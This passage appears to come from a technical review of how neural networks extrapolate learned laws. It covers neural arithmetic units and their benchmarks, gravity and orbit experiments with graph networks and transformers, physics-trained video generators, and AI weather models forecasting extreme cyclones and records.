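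The iNALU's training program checks on every tenth pass through the data whether the loss has stalled at a high level and, if so, restarts with new random weights. Schlör and colleagues tested 27 combinations of average starting values with up to nine restarts per run. The success rate on addition ranged from 0% to 100% across combinations. One combination always succeeded on addition, subtraction and multiplication, but none ever succeeded on division. Mistry and colleagues point out that restarts are practical for a single unit but may take too much computation when the unit is a small part of a large network.

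### A common benchmark

By 2021 there were several competing units and no reliable way to rank them. Schlör and colleagues reported large improvements over the NALU, while Heim and colleagues found the iNALU only slightly better. All had tested networks on supposedly the same task with lists of 100 numbers, but Mistry and colleagues found that the set-ups differed in almost every respect:

| | Madsen and Johansen | Heim and colleagues | Schlör and colleagues |
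|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Training steps | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Random starts | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Division task | a/b | 1/a | a/b |
| Training range for products | 1 to 2 | −1 to 1 | −3 to 3 |

The three groups also scored their runs differently. Heim and colleagues reported median errors, which do not show failures in a minority of runs, while the other two groups checked whether each run met a threshold.

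Mistry and colleagues replaced this with a much smaller test. A single unit receives two numbers and must learn one operation on them, with no irrelevant inputs and no second layer. They trained each unit on nine ranges, with 25 random starts per range and 50,000 steps per run. Each training range had its own test range further out, such as 2 to 6 after training on 1 to 2. They again based the success criterion on a solution whose weights are off by 0.00001.

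The table shows the percentage of successful runs for multiplication and division. With 25 runs, a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%, and a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 87%.

| Training range | NMU × | iNALU × | NALU × | RealNPU ÷ | iNALU ÷ | NALU ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 to −10 | 100 | 12 | 52 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 to −1 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
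| −1.2 to −1.1 | 68 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 to −0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 to 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 100 | 4 | 60 | 88 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 16 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 to 20 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 4 | 20 | 0 |

The exact solution is the same in every row of a column, but changing only the training range can raise the success rate from 0% to 100%. A unit tested only on numbers between 1 and 2 could therefore look either reliable or useless. This sensitivity matters because an arithmetic unit inside a larger network receives whatever numbers the earlier layers produce.

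The NMU's formula may explain its two weak ranges. Its weights start at about 0.5 on average, and at that weight an input of −1 gives a factor of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 = 0. The gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other input's factor, so when both inputs are near −1, both gradients almost vanish at the start of training. Inputs near −15 or −0.15 don't cause this, and the NMU always succeeded on those ranges.

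Addition was easier, and the NAU and the iNALU succeeded in every run on all nine ranges, while the NALU's success rate varied from 0% to 80%. But when Mistry and colleagues added eight irrelevant inputs, even the NAU failed on the ranges from 1.1 to 1.2 and from −1.2 to −1.1. On the larger task with lists of 100 numbers, Madsen and Johansen had found that no unit learned to multiply after training between 1.1 and 1.2. A narrow range makes different formulas hard to tell apart. Between 1.1 and 1.2, for instance, x² differs from the straight line 2.3x − 1.32 by at most 0.0025.

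### Why division is harder

Madsen and Johansen considered learned division impractical because the result grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero. The logarithmic path computes a product of powers, and the derivative of x^w with respect to w is x^w·log x. For w = −1, this is about −460 at x = 0.01 and 0.23 at x = 10. One example with a small denominator can therefore affect the gradient about as much as two thousand ordinary ones, and the squared error makes the imbalance worse.

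Allowing division also makes multiplication harder to learn, since a weight that drifts slightly below zero can make the output explode when its input is tiny. When Madsen and Johansen ruled out negative weights, the success rate on multiplication rose from 31% to 100%. Stacked layers can also overflow by raising inputs to large powers. If each of four inputs has a weight of 1 and the same value x, the first layer outputs x⁴, the second x¹⁶ and the third x⁶⁴. Schlör and colleagues saw a three-layer NALU network fail in its first steps for this kind of reason, and the iNALU caps the output of its multiplicative path at e²⁰, or about 485 million.

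Small denominators cannot be the whole explanation. The RealNPU divided successfully in every run after training on inputs between 1 and 2, but in only 4% of runs after training on inputs between 10 and 20, where none are near zero. In *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021) fixed most of these failures by clipping the RealNPU's weights, narrowing their starting range and adding a penalty for non-integer values. The repaired unit had difficulty on only one of the nine ranges, −2 to 2, where it succeeded in 64% of runs.

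That range includes both tiny numbers and mixed signs. To separate the two causes, Mistry and colleagues made new datasets in which one input was positive and the other negative. The RealNPU had trouble with all of them, even those with no values near zero, so the mixed signs were probably the cause. The cosine in the formula may be part of the reason. Because cos(πw) equals cos(−πw), the sign of the answer doesn't indicate whether to multiply or divide.

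They also designed a new unit, the neural multiplicative reciprocal unit (NMRU). It extends the list of inputs with their reciprocals, so that 3 and 4 become 3, 4, 1/3 and 1/4, and then works much like an NMU:

y = Π (Wᵢ|xᵢ| + 1 − Wᵢ) · cos(Σ Wᵢkᵢ)

Both the product and the sum run over the extended list, and kᵢ is π for a negative entry and 0 for a positive one. To divide 3 by 4, the unit selects 3 and 1/4. Its weights stay between 0 and 1, so no weight has to pass through zero to turn multiplication into division. The training program also limits the size of each gradient step, because reciprocals of small numbers can be very large.

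With two inputs, the NMRU succeeded in every run on all nine ranges. With eight irrelevant inputs added, it succeeded in 91.6% of 225 runs, compared with 85.3% for the repaired RealNPU. The success criterion allowed a typical error of about 0.003, whereas the benchmark allows only about 0.00002 on a quotient of 1. Even so, the results show that gradient descent can learn to divide if the designer supplies the reciprocals. As with other feature maps, training then only has to select the right inputs.

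### Leaving less to training

Curry (2025), in *The Domain Mixed Unit*, reports the best results on the benchmark so far, with success in all 900 runs across four operations, nine ranges and 25 starts. The domain mixed unit (DMU) computes a sum s and a product p, and combines their sizes with two adjustable gate values:

|y| = |s|^G₁ · |p|^G₂

For the inputs 3 and 4, gate values of 1 and 0 give the sum, 7, and gate values of 0 and 1 give the product, 12. If both gates are 0.5, the output is √84, or about 9.2. A second version uses the difference and the quotient instead. Separate formulas determine the sign. As printed, the additive formula uses absolute values, which would turn −3 + 4 into 7, so the code that produced the results presumably keeps the signs.

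Intermediate gate values can still give good approximations. On the smallest negative range, a mixture of 20% sum and 80% product approximated most multiplications, and Curry had to sharpen the gate to get exact multiplication.

The perfect score was on a much easier problem than the one given to the NALU. Curry fixed the weights on the two inputs at 1 and 1 for sums and products, and at 1 and −1 for differences and quotients. Training had to find only the two gate values, which in effect meant choosing between a + b and a × b, or between a − b and a / b. The other high success rates also came after designers had reduced the choices left to training. In Madsen and Johansen's work, the multiplicative path's success rate on multiplication rose from 0% to 31% after they removed the gate, and to 100% after they also removed negative weights.

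The network could represent the exact solution at each of these stages, so this ability does not explain the improvement. These units can express a product with a few whole-number weights that fit the noiseless training data perfectly, but gradient descent often ended at other weights. When Curry let training adjust the weights on the inputs as well as the gate, the DMU's success rate dropped sharply, even with only two inputs. Curry attributes this to saddle points, where the loss is almost flat although a better solution exists, and to slopes that push a weight towards the wrong sign.

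## Tests on physical laws: falling, orbiting and colliding bodies

Many physical laws need only the operations that arithmetic units supply. According to Newton's law of gravitation, for example, two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with the force

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. As with x², a ReLU network can fit this formula closely only over a limited range.

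### Gravity between several bodies

Xu and colleagues tested the law on graph neural networks like those in their shortest-path experiment. Each node was a body with a mass, a position and a velocity. The network had to predict every body's velocity one time step later, which is roughly the old velocity plus the acceleration times the length of the step. The acceleration of body u is

aᵤ = C · Σ mᵥ(xᵥ − xᵤ) / |xᵥ − xᵤ|³

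Here x is position, C is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other bodies v. This is an inverse-square law despite the cube, because the length of the vector xᵥ − xᵤ in the numerator is the distance, which cancels one power in the denominator.

The networks extrapolated poorly to masses and distances outside the training range. Suppose a network has learned the 1/r² force law perfectly for distances between 1 and 2, and continues it in a straight line along the tangent at each end. At a distance of 0.1, it would predict a force of 2.8 instead of 100. Its prediction would fall to zero at a distance of 3 and then turn negative, so the bodies would repel rather than attract each other.

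Xu and colleagues then computed the term mᵥ(xᵥ − xᵤ)/|xᵥ − xᵤ|³ in advance and supplied it as a feature of each connection. The networks already received the masses and positions, so the feature added no information, but it left them only linear steps to learn, and they extrapolated better. It made less difference inside the training range.

The new feature contains the whole law of gravitation except for its constant. The experiment therefore supports the hypothesis that networks extrapolate when they have only linear steps left to learn, but it is not evidence that a network can discover the inverse-square law.

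### Kepler's third law

A planet's distance from its star determines the length of its year. If T is the year in Earth years, a is the planet's average distance in astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and M is the star's mass in solar masses, Kepler's third law is

T = a^1.5 / M^0.5

Aguilar and colleagues tested this law on planets around other stars, using the NASA Exoplanet Archive. They trained on 1,881 planets within 0.5 AU of their star and tested on 481 planets farther out. Taking logarithms turns the law into a weighted sum, so they also supplied log a and log M as inputs and predicted log T. SINDy, shown in the table, is a form of regression that keeps only a few terms from a list of candidates.

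| Inputs | Method | Error inside 0.5 AU | Error beyond 0.5 AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, M | MLP | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| log a, log M | MLP | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| log a, log M | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| log a, log M | SINDy | 3.9% | 2.1% |

The linear regression found exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the true 1.5 and −0.5. Over a tenfold increase in distance, an exponent of 1.493 makes the predicted year only 1.6% too short.

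The error is the average miss divided by the average true period, so the planets with the longest years affect it most. If the first MLP's predictions were all too low, their average was about a fifth of the average true period, as one would expect if they stayed near the longest periods in the training data. Around a star like the Sun, a planet at 0.5 AU takes 129 days to orbit, and one at 5 AU takes 11 years.

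The test may be partly circular. Astronomers usually measure a planet's period directly, estimate the mass of its star, and calculate the distance from those two numbers with Kepler's third law. For planets in the archive whose distances come from this calculation, the regression recovered the formula used to calculate one of its inputs. The leftover error of about 4% would then reflect rounding and inconsistent catalogue entries. The comparison between methods is still fair, because all received the same numbers, but the result does not show that regression could have found Kepler's law in independent measurements.

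The reaction-rate test from the controlled experiments avoids this problem because Aguilar and colleagues simulated the data. The product of the two concentrations in their equation comes from the law of mass action, and linear regression recovered all three constants to machine precision. In both tests, the regression, unlike the MLP, also produced a formula whose exponents or constants a scientist can compare with theory.

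### Settling soil and a vibrating spring

Soil under a new building settles quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, described the settlement after t years by

S(t) = 100(1 − e^(−0.5t)) millimetres

and trained three MLPs on 20 values from the first two years. The networks differed only in their activation function, and all of them fitted the training data to within 2 or 3 mm. At year 10 the true settlement is 99.3 mm. The ReLU network predicted about 290 mm, and the tanh and sigmoid networks predicted 60 or 61 mm.

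By the end of year 2 the soil is settling at 18 mm a year, but the ReLU network's prediction of 290 mm by year 10 requires about 28 mm a year from then on, which is closer to the average over the whole training period, 32 mm a year. The other two networks levelled off, as the soil does, but at the wrong depth. Their predictions for year 10 are slightly below the 63 mm that the soil had already reached by year 2. An engineer who assumed the exponential form would need to estimate only the final settlement and the rate from the same data.

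Researchers can also supply a law through the loss function. A physics-informed neural network is an ordinary MLP whose loss includes a penalty for violating a known differential equation at sampled points. Kumar trained one on a damped oscillation, like that of a weight on a spring that gradually comes to rest. The network received ten measurements from the first 0.36 seconds, and the penalty applied at 30 points in the first second. Its output matched the exact solution throughout that second, then drifted away from it, and no longer oscillated properly by the end of the next second.

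The true oscillation has shrunk to less than 2% of its original size by then, so the error may be small in absolute terms. But the test shows a difference between two ways of supplying a law. A feature such as the inverse-square term of Xu and colleagues computes part of the law at every input, even far outside the training range, whereas a penalty changes the weights only in response to violations at the sampled points. Beyond those points, the loss with the penalty constrains the network's predictions no more than the ordinary loss does.

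### A transformer trained on orbits

In these tests, the experimenters chose the relevant quantities, such as mass, distance or time, whereas Kepler and Newton had to work out which quantities mattered. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) recreated Kepler and Newton's situation in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer only on the positions of planets over time.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, converted each into a sequence of coordinates, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position. At 100 steps ahead, it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

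This success is interpolation, because the new solar systems came from the same distribution as the training data. Vafa and colleagues gave the model a new task, rather than a wider range of orbits, to see whether it would generalise in a Newtonian way.

### The inductive bias probe

Their method, the inductive bias probe, starts from the *state*, a set of quantities that determines everything a theory predicts about a situation. For a planet and its sun, the Newtonian state consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. The experimenter makes up a small dataset in which every output is a simple function of the state, fine-tunes the model on it, and records the model's predictions for new inputs. The experimenter repeats this many times, each time starting from the original model and using a different made-up dataset.

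Many functions of the state fit a few examples, so no single dataset has one correct continuation. But the predictions across all the datasets show how the model generalises. Whichever function it has just learned, a model that generalises from the state should make the same prediction for two planets in the same state, even if they belong to different simulated systems, and usually different predictions for planets in different states.

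When there are finitely many states and the outputs are yes or no, two probabilities capture this:

R = Pr(same prediction, given the same state)

D = 1 − Pr(same prediction, given different states)

A model that always answers yes gets a perfect R but a D of zero, so the probe needs both. Orbits have continuous states, for which the probe uses the average squared gap between the predictions for two inputs x and x′:

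I(x, x′) = −E[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]

Here m_D is the model after fine-tuning on dataset D, and the average is over datasets. Vafa and colleagues compared these values with those of an oracle, a simple model given the true state as input. If the transformer generalised like the oracle, their values would match for every pair of inputs.

With 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the agreement was poor. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

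### Five formulas for gravity

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on a planet, a quantity that Newton's theory defines. Given the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system, the transformer predicted the force poorly at the other points.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions. Symbolic regression searches through combinations of basic operations for a short expression that fits the data. Here it could combine the two masses and the distance by addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions and got five different formulas:

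| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The same search returned Newton's law for all five samples when applied to the oracle's predictions, so it was capable of finding the law.

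Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model and the same set of test systems, so there was only one function to describe. If no formula of the permitted length fits that function well, a search can easily return a different bad fit for each sample. The experiment does show that the force predictions were far from Newtonian.

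The transformer could not have learned a planet's mass from the positions, whereas the oracle received it as an input. A planet's own mass cancels out of the equation for its path, and the simulated planets did not affect one another, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit even though the force on the heavy one is greater.

Vafa and colleagues reduced the handicap of the hidden mass in two ways. For the formula search, they added two labelled points from every test system to the fine-tuning data. The masses are constant within a system, so only the distance still varied. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, so that each body visibly moved the other. This transformer also did poorly on the probe, and the formula found for its force predictions was m₁/e^r. The hidden mass is therefore unlikely to explain the whole failure.

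Their results on the board game Othello suggest another explanation. Models trained to predict legal moves, then fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, often produced an incorrect board that had the same legal moves as the true one. Next-step prediction rewards a model only for distinctions that affect the next step. A model can therefore predict well without distinguishing between situations that a new task requires it to tell apart.

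### Language models and the same task

Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the force task to three language models current in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without identifying the numbers as forces. The models had to predict the forces at the remaining positions.

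Someone who recognised the inverse-square law would need only one of the ten values to calculate the force at another position. In one prompt, the sun is at the origin, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01), and the listed force is 0.0000291. The squared distance is 728.3, so the force at any position is 0.0212 divided by the squared distance. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the force must be 0.0000323.

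Most of the models' answers were poor. Symbolic regression on these answers gave simpler formulas than it had for the transformer, though Vafa and colleagues warn that this may be because fewer solar systems were used. Newton's law appears many times in the training data of all three models, so the test measured whether they could identify an unlabelled quantity and then calculate hundreds of values correctly. A failure at either step gives the same poor score. Much stronger models have since replaced these three.

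### From ellipses to forces

According to Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data in 2023, using a graph network with Newton's laws of motion built in. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for weaker assumptions that would be enough for a transformer, and proposed three inductive biases.

The first is *spatial smoothness*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word in a language model. Each symbol starts training as a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the trained transformer and found that it had only partly learned how the bins were arranged in space. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from its list of numbers explained only 86%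 of the variation. A circular orbit represented by these lists became four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot accurately compute distances or the force that depends on them.

More data or fewer bins help. In experiments on simple sine waves, the unexplained share of the variation followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

for V bins and D training symbols. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. Liu and colleagues preferred to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

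This made the second bias, *spatial stability*, necessary. A network that predicts an orbit step by step uses its own earlier predictions as inputs, so small errors build up. With continuous coordinates, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every size of training set. Vafa and colleagues had found bins more accurate, and Liu and colleagues reproduced that result on large training sets when they left out the noise.

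Even then, the network did not compute forces internally. That required the third bias, *temporal locality*, which limits how many past positions the network can use. In Newtonian mechanics, position and velocity determine what happens next, and two successive positions supply both. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + a(rᵢ)·Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives only rᵢ and rᵢ₋₁ has to work out this acceleration, or something equivalent, to predict accurately. If it receives a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve, as Kepler did.

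To find out which method a network used, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes, which are linear regressions that try to read a quantity from a network's internal values. They probed for the gravitational force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and reported the best result from any layer:

| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
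| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The contrast is clear, but a linear probe is weak evidence of Newtonian reasoning in the short-context network. Rearranging the formula above gives

a(rᵢ) ≈ (rᵢ₊₁ − 2rᵢ + rᵢ₋₁) / Δt²

so the components of the acceleration are a weighted sum of three positions. The network receives two of them and predicts the third. Any accurate network that keeps all three in its internal values will therefore contain the force in a form that a linear probe can read, however it arrived at its prediction. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of the positions, so a successful probe for it is more informative.

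The two-step result also depends on every sun in this dataset having the same mass. In the work of Vafa and colleagues, the suns ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. If the mass varies, two positions are no longer enough to predict the next one, because the same position and velocity lead to different paths around a light sun and a heavy one. The network would need at least a third position to infer the mass. The right context length is therefore part of the knowledge that the designer supplies.

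The ellipse and the force law are both short laws that describe an orbit. When another planet pulls noticeably on the orbiting one, the ellipse is no longer correct, while the force law needs only one more term. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that had learned the force law would extrapolate far better, but they measured accuracy on orbits like those in training. The long-context networks, which had learned the ellipse, were more accurate on those orbits, so a designer who selected models by prediction error would have chosen them.

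### Video generators trained on moving balls

Video makes the problem harder because a model receives only pixels and must extract the positions itself. In 2024, researchers trained video generators from scratch on simulated scenes. The scenes showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball falling along a parabola. Each generator received three frames, enough to infer the speeds, and had to produce the rest of the video. The researchers measured the balls' velocities in the generated frames.

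Inside the training range, more data and larger models both reduced errors. For constant motion, the average velocity error fell from 0.022 for a small model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a model of 310 million weights trained on 3 million videos. The larger model's error was close to the 0.010 error from measuring velocities in correct videos.

For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times its error within that range. Training on more videos did not reliably reduce the error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. The law in this test, that the ball keeps moving at the same velocity, is one of the simplest in physics.

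A third test used new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. The researchers trained on 60 combinations and tested on the other 10. Human judges found 67% of the generated scenes physically implausible with 600,000 training videos, but only 10% with 6 million. The new combinations were strictly outside the training support, but each object in them had appeared in training, and here scale helped a great deal.

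Further experiments suggested that the generators imitated similar training videos. A generator trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction for no physical reason. One trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. The researchers compared attributes two at a time in this way and found that colour most strongly influenced which training examples a generated video resembled, followed by size, velocity and shape.

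The violations show that these generators had not learned the general laws, but the tests are less informative about large commercial video models. Training from scratch let the researchers control the training data exactly, but it also meant that the generators lacked anything a model might learn from millions of ordinary videos.

### Pendulums in pretrained video models

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with six pretrained video models, none of which could produce a normal swing in 60 test cases before further training. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps hanging from a ceiling shaken by an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement and had to generate the lamp's. The loss only compared videos and contained no physical equation.

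Li and colleagues tested separate parts of the pendulum's behaviour because a low average error can hide a violated law. All six models passed a test of whether the lamp swung most strongly when the ceiling moved at the lamp's natural frequency. Five passed a test of whether the lamp stayed on the arc of a circle, as a rigid rod requires.

The hardest check concerned wide swings. A pendulum released at an angle θ (in radians) has the period

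T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16)

where T₀ is its period for tiny swings. A swing from 60° therefore takes about 7% longer than one from 10°. This effect was barely present in the fine-tuning data, where it accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement of the swing, mostly in the 1% of clips with swings beyond 45°. Five of the six models still reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a correct swing. When Li and colleagues replaced those two seconds with a false swing whose period did not depend on the angle, the effect remained, so the models were not simply copying the period they had just seen.

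Most of the models failed when given only a still image of a lamp at 60°. Only Wan lengthened the period correctly, in three of four repetitions. Hunyuan, which had the second-lowest overall error, left the lamp motionless in mid-air, although it could produce the correct swing when given two seconds of motion. Li and colleagues conclude that a model may reproduce a law and still fail to infer the starting state it needs. A test that scores only the final video cannot distinguish this failure from a failure to reproduce the law.

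Wide swings were rare in training but not absent, so the clearest test of extrapolation used rods of new lengths. The lamps in the fine-tuning videos had effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and the test included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. For each generated video, Li and colleagues calculated the length that would explain the motion. With Wan, the calculated length fell outside the training range, on the correct side, in all 36 fits, and the median error in length was at most 6.3%. Three other pretrained models also extrapolated in all or nearly all cases.

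Li and colleagues also trained two models on the same videos without using a pretrained generator. Their errors on held-out cases were about half of Wan's. But their lengths extrapolated in only 14 to 18 of the 36 fits, and when a scene contained three lamps, they merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training video. Choosing the model with the lowest error on familiar cases would again have selected one that extrapolated worse.

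Pretraining therefore made a large difference, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. Although the new lengths lay outside the fine-tuning data, the pretraining videos may well have included swinging objects of many lengths. The extrapolation was also small, because a pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length, and going from 1.51 to 1.76 metres lengthens the period by only 8%. The earlier study with balls was a stricter test of whether a model had found a law by itself, while the pendulum study better shows what a pretrained model can do with a little new data.

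Collisions remained difficult for one version of Wan that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on pendulums and on a block that rocks on a shaking floor. The block should lose speed abruptly each time it hits the floor, but in the generated videos it lost only 31% as much speed as it should have. A possible reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that an impact lasts an instant and contributes little to the training loss, whereas gravity affects every frame of a swing.

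In the benchmark *Apple-π* (2026), video models generally scored lower when several laws applied in succession than when one law governed the whole scene. If an object falls and then collides, for example, its speed at the end of the fall determines the outcome of the collision, so an error in the first part carries over into the second. The models also scored lower on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the same laws govern both.

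## Evidence from working systems: weather and climate models

Weather services already use neural networks trained on past weather to make forecasts. Researchers can use these networks to test learned physics on realistic data at full scale, but the causes of errors are harder to identify than in a synthetic test. Nobody can write down an exact solution for the atmosphere, so they cannot check whether a network is unable to represent the physical law or could represent it but did not learn it.

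A traditional forecast divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves the equations of fluid motion step by step, starting from the current weather. A learned model replaces the equations with a network that takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six or twelve hours later, then uses that prediction as the next input. Most learned models are trained on data from 1979 onwards in ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model. Once trained, they run at least 10,000 times faster than traditional models.

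### Removing the strongest cyclones

The most controlled experiment on such a model concerns "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong cyclones from the training data of the learned model FourCastNet and tested it on even stronger ones.

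The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues removed every global snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This took out a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure fell below 970 hPa, which corresponds to Category 5 in ERA5.

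For comparison, they trained networks on the full data and on data with the same number of snapshots removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept. Two further training sets lacked strong cyclones in only one region, the western Pacific for one set and the North Atlantic for the other. They trained five networks with different random initializations on each of the five sets, and ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states per storm.

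For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong cyclones fell below 970 hPa. Networks trained without such storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and their pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The pattern was the same across the 20 storms. When a forecast started from a storm already below 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted a return towards the pressures in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

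Standard accuracy measures did not reveal the problem. All these networks forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of cyclones about equally well.

The networks could generally handle low pressure, because their training data still included storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, and the two kinds have different relationships between pressure and wind. The training data therefore covered the pressure of a Category 5 cyclone but not its combination of pressure and wind.

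Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped much more. Networks trained without the strong cyclones of only one basin predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and many forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data on 3 of 13 storms. GraphCast, another learned model, similarly predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, suggest that such success may depend on similar past extremes in other regions.

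Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a short law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds of a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a measure of the effect of the Earth's rotation. The inward push of the pressure, on the left side, balances the two outward effects on the right.

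The cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this balance equation at all distances from the centre. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km, to about the same degree whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. The networks trained on the full data therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly well without having learned the balance, much as the transformer trained on orbits predicted them without learning Newton's law. Sun and colleagues attribute the other networks' failure on strong storms to the missing examples, since both groups violated the balance about equally.

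They tested only FourCastNet, which takes relatively little compute to train, although each of the 25 networks still took about a week on four GPUs. They expect other models to fail in the same way because those models learn in the same way, but that remains a prediction.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues tested three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, without retraining them, against HRES, the leading physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They defined a record for each grid cell and calendar month as the most extreme ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, the weather over land broke heat records in 162,751 cases, cold records in 32,991 and wind records in 53,345.

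Across all weather conditions, the learned models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, with the largest advantage in forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old record. A hard cap would add a full degree of error for each extra degree of heat. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

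But even the best possible forecast can show the same growing bias. Models trained with squared error learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 40°C, and the forecaster knows that the temperature on a certain day follows a normal distribution with a mean of 39°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. The best forecast under squared error is 39°C. On days that turn out hotter than 40°C, this forecast is 1.5°C too low on average. For days above 41°C it is 2.4°C too low, and for days above 42°C it is 3.3°C too low. The bias grows almost linearly with the threshold.

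This selection effect doesn't explain why HRES did better. If the single HRES forecast were a random draw from the same distribution, it would be too low by the same amount on average. One possible reason for its advantage is that it predicts extreme heat too often, as Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found for 2022. The table shows their results for heat records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

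| Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Forecast records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records but raised the most false alarms. It scored better than the learned models when Biegert and colleagues counted only the records that occurred, but worse at longer lead times when they used a score that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. All four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records. The table also rules out a hard cap at the old local records, because Pangu-Weather forecast values above them even though its training data ended in 2017.

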